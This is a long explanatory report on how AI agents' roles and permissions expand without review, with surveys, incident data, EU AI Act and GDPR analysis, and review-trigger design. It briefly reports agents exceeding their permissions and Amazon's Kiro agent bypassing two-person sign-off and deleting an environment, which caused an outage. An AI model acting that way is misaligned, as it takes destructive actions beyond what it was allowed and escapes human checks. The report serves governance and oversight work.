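Companies that sell controls for agents benefit when customers worry about agents, and they sometimes claim more in their announcements than their survey answers support. Token Security's survey headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported discovering previously unknown agents in the past year, so those agents were no longer unknown. A company with good search tools would also be more likely to find such agents than one that never looked.

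Baron's summary likewise states that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. In the detailed results, 32% can do so "very clearly", so the 68% includes anyone who chose a milder answer. In the Zenity announcement, the company's chief executive calls violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". This figure probably comes from the 8% of respondents who said their agents never exceed their permissions, but the same announcement puts the share whose agents have done so at 53%.

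The surveys also disagree. Zenity put the share of organisations with an agent incident in the past year at 47%, and Token Security put it at 65%. Gravitee, another company that sells agent management software, put it at 88% in an announcement on CIO Dive (2026), but its figure includes suspected incidents as well as known ones. Strata found that 21% of organisations have a real-time register of agents, while SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, an article on research by the analyst firm EMA, reports that 53% have an automated central inventory. Differences in the wording of the questions and in who answered them could explain much of this disagreement.

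Consultancies' figures also need careful interpretation. Deloitte reports that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack "mature" governance for agents, a term that covers clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. An organisation could review every change to an agent and still be counted in that 80% because it has no real-time monitoring.

Surveys by companies with a commercial interest can still be accurate, and some of their results are reassuring. In Token Security's survey, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails defining agents' boundaries.

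A bigger problem is that most of these percentages are shares of organisations, not agents, so the same percentage can result from very different rates per agent. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of exceeding its permissions in a given year, a company with 75 agents would have a 53% chance of at least one violation, the same as the share in Zenity's survey. If the chance per agent were 10%, a company with only seven agents would have about the same chance of a violation.

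### What 695 reported failures show

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University instead collected reported incidents and sorted them by what went wrong between people and agents. Their November 2026 study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, includes the failed vending business.

The incidents came from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which held 3,754 records between them in June 2026. A search for records that involved any of 98 agent products, had the tag "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title found 979, of which 29 were duplicates. After the rest were checked against news reports, 255 were excluded because they didn't involve an agent, an actual failure, or a problem in how the agent and people interacted, which left 695.

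To test their search, the researchers then read 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all that qualified. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the list of failure types looks more reliable than the counts.

Two of the study's twelve categories come close to role expansion. "Accumulated behavioral drift" covers agents whose behaviour moves away from their intended role or from what users currently want, and accounts for 56 incidents (8%). "Overextension of delegated authority" covers permissions or decisions granted for one purpose that gradually extend to others, and accounts for 44 incidents (6%). An incident can belong to both categories, so together they cover between 56 and 100 incidents.

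Most of the examples bear little resemblance to a staff assistant that starts serving customers. The drift category includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive within hours of its release in 2016, and ChatGPT calling users by first names they had never given it. The authority category includes Microsoft Copilot returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In these cases, a product misbehaved or kept old access, but no organisation had given it a new role.

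Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, is the closest match. In December 2025, it inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off Amazon normally required for changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after the outage. Kiro's users were still internal, but its authority had grown enough for one of its decisions to affect customers.

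The study can't show how often role expansion escapes review. Its two collections contain failures that became public, and the researchers warn that these may lean towards severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Failures that companies catch internally rarely appear. An agent that takes on a new role and does it well wouldn't appear at all, even if nobody had reviewed the change. There is also no count of the agents that ran without a reported failure, so the 8% is a share of known incidents and can't be used to estimate the chance that a given agent will drift.

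Both collections also omit how much autonomy the agent had and whether there was a checkpoint before it acted. Even when an agent had clearly moved beyond its original role, a reader often couldn't tell whether someone had approved the change.

### Whether it happens, and how often

The clinical use of chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows that some role expansion escapes review. This case is the strongest evidence, and a watchdog with no commercial interest examined it. However, it involved a change in the tools' purpose and authority, not their audience.

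The evidence is weaker for a staff agent that begins to answer outsiders. Microsoft's researchers repeatedly see agents that require no login or are shared too broadly. These agents belong to real organisations, so this is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But the researchers don't report what anyone had approved, and some of the agents may have been public by design. The change takes so little effort that someone has probably made it without a review, but this is an inference from the product settings, not a finding about a known company.

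None of these sources supports an estimate of how often role expansion escapes review. To make one, researchers would need a defined group of agents, a record of every change to their roles over a year or so, and the dates of all their reviews. They could then calculate the share of expansions that nobody reviewed, which would show how well organisations catch changes, and the share of all agents with an unreviewed expansion, which would show how widespread the problem is. A company that reviews only half of its role expansions may still have few agents in unapproved roles if roles seldom change.

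A company could start by comparing the dates of new channels, connectors and login settings in its own records with the dates of its reviews. This would undercount unreviewed expansions, because those that came from habit wouldn't appear in the records.

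## Laws and supplier terms that apply when an agent's use changes

Using an agent for something new can create legal duties even if nobody has changed the software, so a company that doesn't notice the new use may miss them. Few specific rules apply to an agent that answers staff questions about holiday policy. If the same agent starts comparing job applicants or replying to customers, the company may have to assess the agent's risks, tell people they are dealing with software, or pay compensation for its mistakes.

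### How the EU AI Act treats a change of purpose

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties, including managing risks, keeping technical documentation and carrying out a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

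A company that builds its own agent on a supplier's platform may be both provider and deployer. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an employer that turns a general-purpose system into an assistant for questions about internal policies. The firm says that deciding whether changing a system makes an employer its provider often takes case-by-case analysis.

The EU AI Act classifies systems such as recruitment tools by their *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Staff can therefore use an agent for something new without changing its intended purpose under the Act.

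Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose assessed. The system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

This rule doesn't help much with an internal agent that was never high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare the change with.

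Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk (current text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). Schnurr stresses that the change of purpose triggers this rule, even if the software stays the same.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore take on a provider's duties for a model it can't inspect. Article 25(4) separately requires component suppliers to agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system, and it has no such exception.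 Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses could still have to help under that rule.

#### When the rules apply

Article 25 doesn't apply to recruitment agents yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

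A high-risk system already in service on that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose recruiters start using a staff agent to rank applicants in 2026 and nobody alters its design. On a literal reading, the exception could exempt that use indefinitely. It wouldn't apply if they started in 2028, because the agent was not a high-risk system when the rules began to apply. The company's duties would therefore depend on when recruiters began using the agent this way, which the company may be unable to prove.

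The exception may not last long in practice. A recital to the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a major model update from the supplier could end the exception.

### When people must know they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement doesn't cover these systems.

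An employee who opens an agent called "HR assistant" in the staff chat will usually find it obvious that the agent is an AI, but a customer who gets an email signed "Anna from support" won't. A notice that was unnecessary inside the company can therefore become compulsory when the agent starts dealing with customers. The duty falls on the provider, so a company that built the agent itself would have to add the notice. A company that bought the agent should check whether the notice appears in the new channel.

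Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty extends to anyone whose rights or interests the agent's actions affect, including someone who receives an email the agent sends on a user's behalf. This goes further than Article 50(1), which covers people who interact directly with a system. Their reading is convincing when an agent sends a message and then answers the reply, but harder to defend when an employee has read, edited and sent the agent's draft.

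A disclosure duty can also start to apply when staff review an agent's text less carefully. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A city council that publishes flood advice drafted by an agent could rely on this exception while a press officer checks each notice. If the officer starts approving notices unread, the council loses the exception, even though its publishing software looks the same.

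Companies that retrain general-purpose models may also lose an exemption when a model's use changes. The Act has lighter rules for a company's own general-purpose model if the company uses it only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. Schnurr warns that a back-office model may come to support a customer-facing service, which would remove the exemption. This probably affects few companies because, according to Nannini and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company as a model's new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify the model.

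### An HR agent that starts ranking applicants

Suppose a company approves an agent to answer employees' questions about holidays and parental leave. A recruiter pastes in some CVs and asks for summaries, then for a table comparing the candidates. Within a few months, the recruitment team has the agent rank every applicant and interviews only the top ten.

| What staff ask the agent to do | Likely status under the high-risk rules |
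|---|---|
| Explain the holiday policy | Not high-risk |
| Summarise CVs that recruiters also read | Unclear |
| Compare applicants' skills and experience | Unclear, but closer to high-risk |
| Rank applicants for interview | High-risk |

Schnurr discusses a very similar case, in which HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise documents and compare skills, and finds the law unclear. The law is much clearer when the agent itself ranks applicants, because Annex III covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An agent that scores applicants on their experience and abilities would almost certainly be profiling them.

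The company probably can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter make the final choice. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes it (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). This test seems easier to meet than the US test of whether AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

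#### Who becomes the provider

Whether an agent is classified as high-risk depends partly on what its supplier has written about it. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless their providers clearly and consistently exclude those purposes. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives agent platforms as an example and advises their providers to exclude high-risk uses in technical documents, marketing and contracts.

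The company's legal role can depend on how the supplier describes the agent, even when the same recruiters use the same software. If the supplier has excluded recruitment in all its materials, the company has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider, probably without the supplier's help. If the supplier advertises the agent to recruiters, the agent may already be high-risk, with the supplier as its provider. The company would then have a deployer's duties, such as overseeing the agent and telling applicants about it.

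As the provider, the company would need to set up risk management, write technical documentation, keep logs, build in human oversight and test accuracy. For a recruitment system, it could carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body, and would then have to register the system in an EU database. These steps are meant to come before the system is used, but in this example the recruiters have been using it to rank people for months.

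#### Whether a habit can modify a purpose

The recruiters changed what the agent does, but perhaps not its "intended purpose". On a literal reading, that purpose is whatever the provider's documents describe, so the recruiters are misusing the agent and Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply. A company would then benefit from writing nothing down and not asking what its staff do. On a broader reading, a company modifies the purpose by using the agent differently, so it might become a provider because one recruiter used the agent on ten CVs.

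Schnurr worries that the broader reading would set a low threshold, class many deployers as providers and undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies like these may prefer a high threshold, but the concern is reasonable. A sensible middle position would be to apply the rule once a practice is settled and managers know about it, or would have known if they had asked.

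Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to address gradual change through the everyday actions of staff. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, although this would add to companies' costs.

Under any reading, the Act gives the company no way to notice that its duties have changed. Schnurr finds no apparent duty to tell the original provider about a modification, and a supplier that sells access to a model through a programming interface may be unable to see how each customer uses it. The recruiters, who do know how the agent is being used, are unlikely to know that this use has legal consequences.

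### Behaviour that shifts while an agent runs

An agent's behaviour can also change without a new release or a new request from staff, for example when it builds up memories over many sessions or combines its tools in ways that nobody tested. For agents that are already high-risk, it is an open question whether such a change counts as a substantial modification.

Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, give different answers for different causes:

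- **Planned adaptation**, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning**, such as retraining on conversations with users, may be one if the first assessment didn't cover it.
- **Emergent drift**, such as new uses of tools or a gradual shift caused by stored memories, is the hardest to classify, because the provider may be unable to tell whether the agent is still within the limits it assessed.

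They conclude that a provider can't lawfully put a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market, because a provider that can't detect drift can't show that the agent still meets the requirements for oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. The argument applies whether or not drift legally counts as a modification, since the provider has to prove compliance either way. They describe this as current law, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the requirements, which will apply to recruitment agents from December 2027.

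It is hard to decide how much tracing is enough. Language models behave differently from one run to the next, so a very strict standard would exclude almost every agent. Nannini and colleagues propose taking regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and monitoring that triggers a reassessment when behaviour passes a set threshold. They also say that nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating this kind of drift, which would leave each provider to choose its own thresholds.

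EU product law doesn't fit continuous change well. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software change is substantial if it alters the product's functions in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate and changes or increases the hazard, and the product is then made available again. An agent that changes gradually may never have a release date that marks the change. Schnurr adds that Article 25(1)(c) isn't well suited to an agent that moves into high-risk work through its own actions, because nobody has decided to use it that way.

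Schnurr also shows how a system's risk can change even if the system itself doesn't. In a hypothetical hospital, one vendor's software scores patients' surgical risk, and another vendor's software uses those scores to set the sensitivity of a ward alarm. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The first vendor planned the update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm's makers tested it with the old scores, and it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Companies that let one agent call another could have the same problem.

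### Data protection duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent handles personal data, whether or not the AI Act classes the agent as high-risk. The Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, under this guidance an organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes stays legally responsible for the data, however independently the agent works.

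Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't then use it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, it has to consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the kind of data, the consequences for people and any safeguards.

For example, an HR agent may read attendance records to tell employees how much leave they have left. If a manager asks it who should be on a redundancy list, the agent can answer using the same records and permissions. This new use has little connection with the original purpose and could lead to people losing their jobs, so it would be hard to justify as compatible with that purpose. Even if the company has a legal basis for the new use, it generally has to tell employees about it first.

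An agent's memory can cause the same problem. The Spanish authority says organisations should separate the memory by user and activity and limit how long they store it. Otherwise, an agent that answered an employee's question about sick leave might draw on that conversation when a manager asks about promotions.

The authority also recommends a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. This rule of thumb is not a separate legal requirement, but it can show when a small change matters. An agent that reads customer records and issues refunds by itself already has two of the three properties, and connecting it to a public mailbox would add the third, untrusted input.

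#### Impact assessments and automated decisions

Organisations must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(11) requires them to review whether the processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. The holiday agent may never have needed an assessment, so when it starts ranking applicants, the company may have nothing to review and would need to carry out a first assessment. The article doesn't specify how the company should find out that the risk has changed.

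Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows such decisions only in limited cases, such as with explicit consent, and usually with a right to human intervention. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant could make a similar argument about a ranking that recruiters routinely follow. The company's use of the agent may therefore come under Article 22 when recruiters stop reading the applications, even if the agent still produces its list in the same way.

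The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Parliament and Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes after the AI changes had become law.

### Rules for US banks and Canadian departments

US bank regulators directly address changes in how a model is used, but their advice doesn't cover agents. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces guidance from 2011. The new guidance advises banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and to review their existing controls. It also warns that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it.

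The guidance also lets a bank treat a model as immaterial because of its purpose and how little business depends on it. The bank should still track the model's performance and the conditions under which its use could become material. A similar rule could have helped the Department of Veterans Affairs with its chat tools.

However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, agents remain subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks, and the regulators plan to request information about how banks use AI. So a bank has specific advice to follow when it extends a credit model from car loans to mortgages, but only general principles when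 an AI agent built for its staff starts answering mortgage customers.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to update a system's impact assessment when its functionality or scope changes, but a department may have no assessment to update. Suppose an agent explains benefit rules to civil servants, and they start asking it whether particular claimants qualify. The agent now supports administrative decisions, so the department needs to do a first assessment. No scheduled review would reveal the change, because nobody had registered the agent as a decision system.

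### Liability for what a chatbot says

An organisation can be liable for an agent's answers to customers even if no special AI rule applies. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy.

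Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers also had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

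The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked. The chatbot was also public from the start, so its role hadn't expanded. But the tribunal's reasoning rests on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, and it would apply equally to a staff agent that a company had opened to customers. An employee can check a wrong answer about fares with a colleague before anyone loses money, whereas a customer may rely on it and buy a ticket. Without a new review, the company could be in a worse position because it would have little evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

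### What model suppliers' terms require

A new role can also bring an agent under different conditions in its model supplier's usage policy. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, treated internal and external uses differently. In high-risk areas such as law, health, insurance, finance and employment, it required a qualified professional to review output and the company to disclose its use of AI. Anthropic explained that these requirements applied to "consumer-facing" output, not to dealings between businesses. Customer-facing chatbots and other "external-facing" agents also had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, whatever the subject.

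An insurer could therefore let an agent explain policy exclusions to its claims staff without meeting those high-risk requirements. If it gave policyholders access to the same agent, it would need a professional to review the answers before they were sent. This might make live chat impractical, so the insurer would want to know about the requirement before launch.

OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, credit and housing, without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 similarly prohibited automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas without human supervision. Under either policy, a company could break the terms by giving an agent authority to make such decisions alone, even if only employees ever used it.

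The policies could give different results for the HR agent. Recruiters who let it reject applicants without checking its decisions would probably breach OpenAI's and Google's terms. Anthropic listed employment as a high-risk area, but a ranking that only recruiters see isn't obviously consumer-facing, even though it affects people outside the company. A cautious company would apply the stricter reading.

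A company can't rely on its supplier to point out that different conditions now apply. The supplier may see the text that passes through its model without knowing whether a recruiter read the applications or who received the answer. If the supplier does discover a breach, it can suspend the company's access, which would also cut off employees who still use the agent to check their holiday allowance.

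## Which changes should trigger a new review

A *change trigger* is an event or measurement that requires someone to decide whether an agent needs a new review. The decision may take five minutes, and often the agent won't need one. Without a trigger, nobody has to decide, and an approval can stay in place long after the agent's job has changed.

Legal definitions of a modification supply a few triggers, but they apply to a minority of agents. For the rest, a company has to choose its own triggers, which can be a new release, a changed setting, a scheduled date or a change in how people use the agent.

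### Four kinds of trigger

A *release trigger* starts a review when there is a new version of the agent's software or of the model behind it. It is easy to set up because engineers usually keep a list of releases already. It detects changes in how the agent works, such as a new model that follows instructions less strictly, but misses any change that people make through settings or habits. It also depends on the supplier announcing model updates, and can lead to repeated testing of an agent whose role never changes.

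An *attribute trigger* responds when a recorded fact about the agent changes, such as its channels, login setting, connectors, sharing list or credentials. It can detect a change on the same day, often before anyone has used the new access. To use it, the company needs a list of its agents, a way to collect their settings and someone to look at the changes. It misses changes in how people use the agent and changes in other systems, such as a contractor joining a Slack channel that the agent is in.

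A *date trigger* is a fixed review date. The review can detect anything the reviewer thinks to ask about, including habits, and needs no monitoring software. But if changes happen at random times, an annual review finds them six months later on average. Quarterly reviews cut the average delay to about six weeks, but with 200 agents and two hours per review, they take 1,600 hours a year instead of 400, mostly spent on agents that haven't changed.

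A *use trigger* starts a review when people use an agent outside its approved envelope. To detect this, the company might read a sample of requests each month or measure how long staff look at a draft before they send it. No other trigger can detect a new habit soon after it forms. But reading samples takes time, and staff may object to colleagues seeing their requests. A sample can also miss rare uses. A random sample of 50 requests will almost certainly include a new use that makes up 10% of all requests, but it has more than a one in three chance of missing one that makes up only 2%.

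### From internal drafts to the company website

Suppose a furniture retailer builds an agent on a no-code platform and approves it in January. Eight people use it to turn product manuals into draft help articles for shop staff, and an editor checks every article. The agent runs on the same model all year.

- **February:** A writer connects the agent to customer records, to find out which problems come up most.
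- **March:** The team shares it with all 600 employees, because colleagues keep asking for access.
- **April:** Support staff start asking it how to answer particular customers, and paste its answers into emails.
- **June:** A maker adds a send button to save them the pasting.
- **August:** The maker lets the agent send replies alone when an order is worth less than €50.
- **October:** The retailer puts the agent on its website, without a login.

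| Step | Part of the role that changes | Release trigger | Attribute trigger | Use trigger | Wait for the next January review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-records connector | Data and tools | No | Yes | Once people use it | 11 months |
| Sharing with all staff | Audience | No | Yes | Once new people use it | 10 months |
| Pasting answers to customers | Purpose, audience and authority | No | No | Yes | 9 months |
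| Send button | Data and tools | No | Yes | Once people use it | 7 months |
| Sending low-value replies alone | Authority | No | Yes, if it covers approval settings | Once replies go out | 5 months |
| Website | Audience and inputs | No | Yes | Once visitors use it | 3 months |

A trigger tied to model releases catches none of these steps, because the model never changes. If the supplier had updated it in May, the retailer would probably have repeated the January tests. The agent might have passed them all, since they covered help articles and not replies to customers. A retailer that wrote its own agent software would have done slightly better, because adding the send button or the website version would probably have required a software release, and a trigger on those releases could have caught both changes.

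The pasting changes no setting, so the platform's record of the agent looks the same in April as in March. The requests do change, from a writer asking for an article about returns in January to a support worker asking in April what to tell a customer whose table arrived with a scratched leg. Someone who reads a sample of requests could notice this within weeks. By the following January, the send button has replaced the pasting, so an annual reviewer might never learn how the agent's answers first reached customers.

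The retailer could combine triggers. It could put attribute triggers on every agent and use them to decide which agents to observe more closely. The customer-records connector would have been a good reason to start sampling requests in February, two months before the pasting began. An annual review could catch changes that the attribute triggers and sampling missed, and a release trigger would prompt new tests when the model changed.

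### Comparing each change with the original approval

In January the retailer approved a writing aid for eight employees, and by October the public could question an agent with access to customer records. Each step seemed like a small change from the one before. The send button only replaced copying and pasting, letting the agent send low-value replies on its own only saved a click, and customers on the website got answers much like those they already received by email.

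Suppose the retailer requires a review when an agent's risk score rises by 10 points, and each of the six steps adds 4. No step triggers a review if the retailer compares each version with the previous one. If it instead compares each version with the one approved in January, the score has risen by 12 points when the pasting starts, which triggers a review. Even if nobody notices the pasting, the score would still pass the limit when the maker adds the send button.

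The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule for this problem in medical devices. Manufacturers need FDA clearance before they sell many devices, and again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance tells them to compare each changed device with the "original device", usually the most recently cleared version. They can make several small changes without a new application, but they must document them and should apply when the cumulative effect crosses that threshold. If they make several changes at once, they should assess each one separately and then all of them together. This guidance leaves software changes to a companion document, but the reasoning applies to any series of small changes.

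For agents, the rule means that only a full review should reset the baseline. If someone decides in March that sharing the agent with all staff needs no review, the next change should still be compared with the version reviewed in January. Otherwise each decision not to review becomes a precedent for the next, as happened with the damaged O-rings at NASA.

Automatic measurements can drift in the same way. *Spec*, an unofficial playbook for companies that use agents on Microsoft's platform, suggests an alert when an agent's activity passes three times its weekly median. Suppose activity grows by 10% a week. If the company calculates the median from the previous eight weeks, each new week is only about 1.5 times the median, and the alert never goes off. If it instead compares activity with the level at approval, the alert goes off in the twelfth week.

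### Approving some changes in advance

A company can avoid some reviews by assessing likely changes before anyone makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how makers of AI medical devices can do this. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. A plan has three parts:

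- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, and what results the device must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. All of them must keep the device within its intended use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds in its summary of the August 2025 guidance that the manufacturer must assess the effects of the changes individually and cumulatively, and that most changes to the plan itself require a new submission.

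One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles an internal agent that becomes external. A program analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care providers with diagnosis. Its plan allows the manufacturer to extend it to smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum standard, as long as the program performs as well as the plan requires. The manufacturer can therefore add two new phones without a new submission. It then wants to release a version that would analyse lesions in the same way but tell patients directly to see a dermatologist if a lesion looked suspicious. The FDA would require a new submission for this version, because making the program patient-facing brings "many new, unconsidered risks".

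In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and unexpectedly finds that it can now predict instability. The manufacturer would need a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A company that discovers its drafting agent is good at answering customers is in a similar position, because it hasn't tested the agent in that role.

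The furniture retailer could have written a short plan in January. The plan might have allowed the team to add manuals for new products and give new writers access, provided the agent still passed an agreed set of tests. Such a plan could not have covered the website, because using the agent there changed its purpose.

Advance approval, as the FDA uses it for devices, works less well for changes that nobody plans. A device manufacturer controls when its product changes, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizing devices, if the manufacturer departs from the plan. Any of the retailer's 600 employees could start pasting the agent's answers into messages to customers without knowing that a plan existed. Advance approval reduces the number of reviews, but the company still needs triggers to detect changes outside the plan.

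### Matching the response to the change

The US government sorts changes to its cloud services by how much they matter. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, published its current rules in June 2026, and they become compulsory for existing services from January 2027, with a grace period. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to place every significant change in one of four categories:

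| Category | Typical change | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal maintenance, such as patching software | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects customer data in a new way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the change |
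| Certification class change | Moving the service to a different certification class | Get a new assessment |

Under FedRAMP, a change that doesn't fit any other category counts as adaptive. This is a good default for agents too, because someone will hear about a change even when the person making it isn't sure how to classify it. The two AI examples are also useful because FedRAMP treats them differently based on what happens to customer data, even though both add something to a service.

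Some of FedRAMP's other tests, such as whether a change needs significant new development or its own budget, would mislead a company that applied them to agents. Effort is a reasonable sign of a change's importance for a cloud service. But removing an agent's login requirement takes one click, so a test based on effort would classify one of the most serious changes as trivial. FedRAMP's list of routine changes also includes updating firewall rules, which control what traffic can reach a system. For an agent, a change in who can reach it may be what needs a review.

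The retailer could adapt the categories by asking how each change affects the approved envelope. Correcting a product manual would be routine, and adding a second team of article writers would be adaptive. Adding the customer-records connector, the send button or the website would be transformative, and the retailer should review each of these changes before it goes live. Sharing the agent with all staff would also be transformative if the agent reads customer records through its maker's account, because 600 people would then have a way to see those records, even though the change might look adaptive in isolation.

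FedRAMP lets a provider make even a transformative change immediately in an emergency, but the provider must still notify the people affected and complete the assessment afterwards. A retailer whose phone lines fail might want to put its agent on the website that day. Under a similar exception, it could do so openly, and the change would still trigger a review.

### Reassessment under ISO standards

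International standards combine scheduled reviews with reviews prompted by changes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. According to Cyberday's *8.4*, a compliance software company's summary of one of its clauses, organisations must assess an AI system's impact at scheduled intervals and when significant changes are proposed or have already been made. Covering changes already made is important for agents because a company usually discovers a new way of using one after it has become routine.

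A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, goes into more detail about what counts as a change. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft, lists changes to:

- the system's intended use, including its users
- customers' expectations
- the system itself, including its data, complexity and performance
- the environment in which it operates
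- the wider context, including laws, contracts, internal policies and the people affected

This list covers far more than new software. Sharing the retailer's agent with all staff and putting it on the website both change its users, so either would be a reason to reassess it. The draft also says that organisations should reassess an agent before making the change, whereas FedRAMP lets providers give notice of an adaptive change afterwards.

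CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the standard as published in May 2025, says reassessment "is required" after such changes. The standard's final draft says only that an organisation "should consider" it. The standard is guidance, and organisations don't need certification to use it, so a company that wants a firm obligation has to write one into its own policy.

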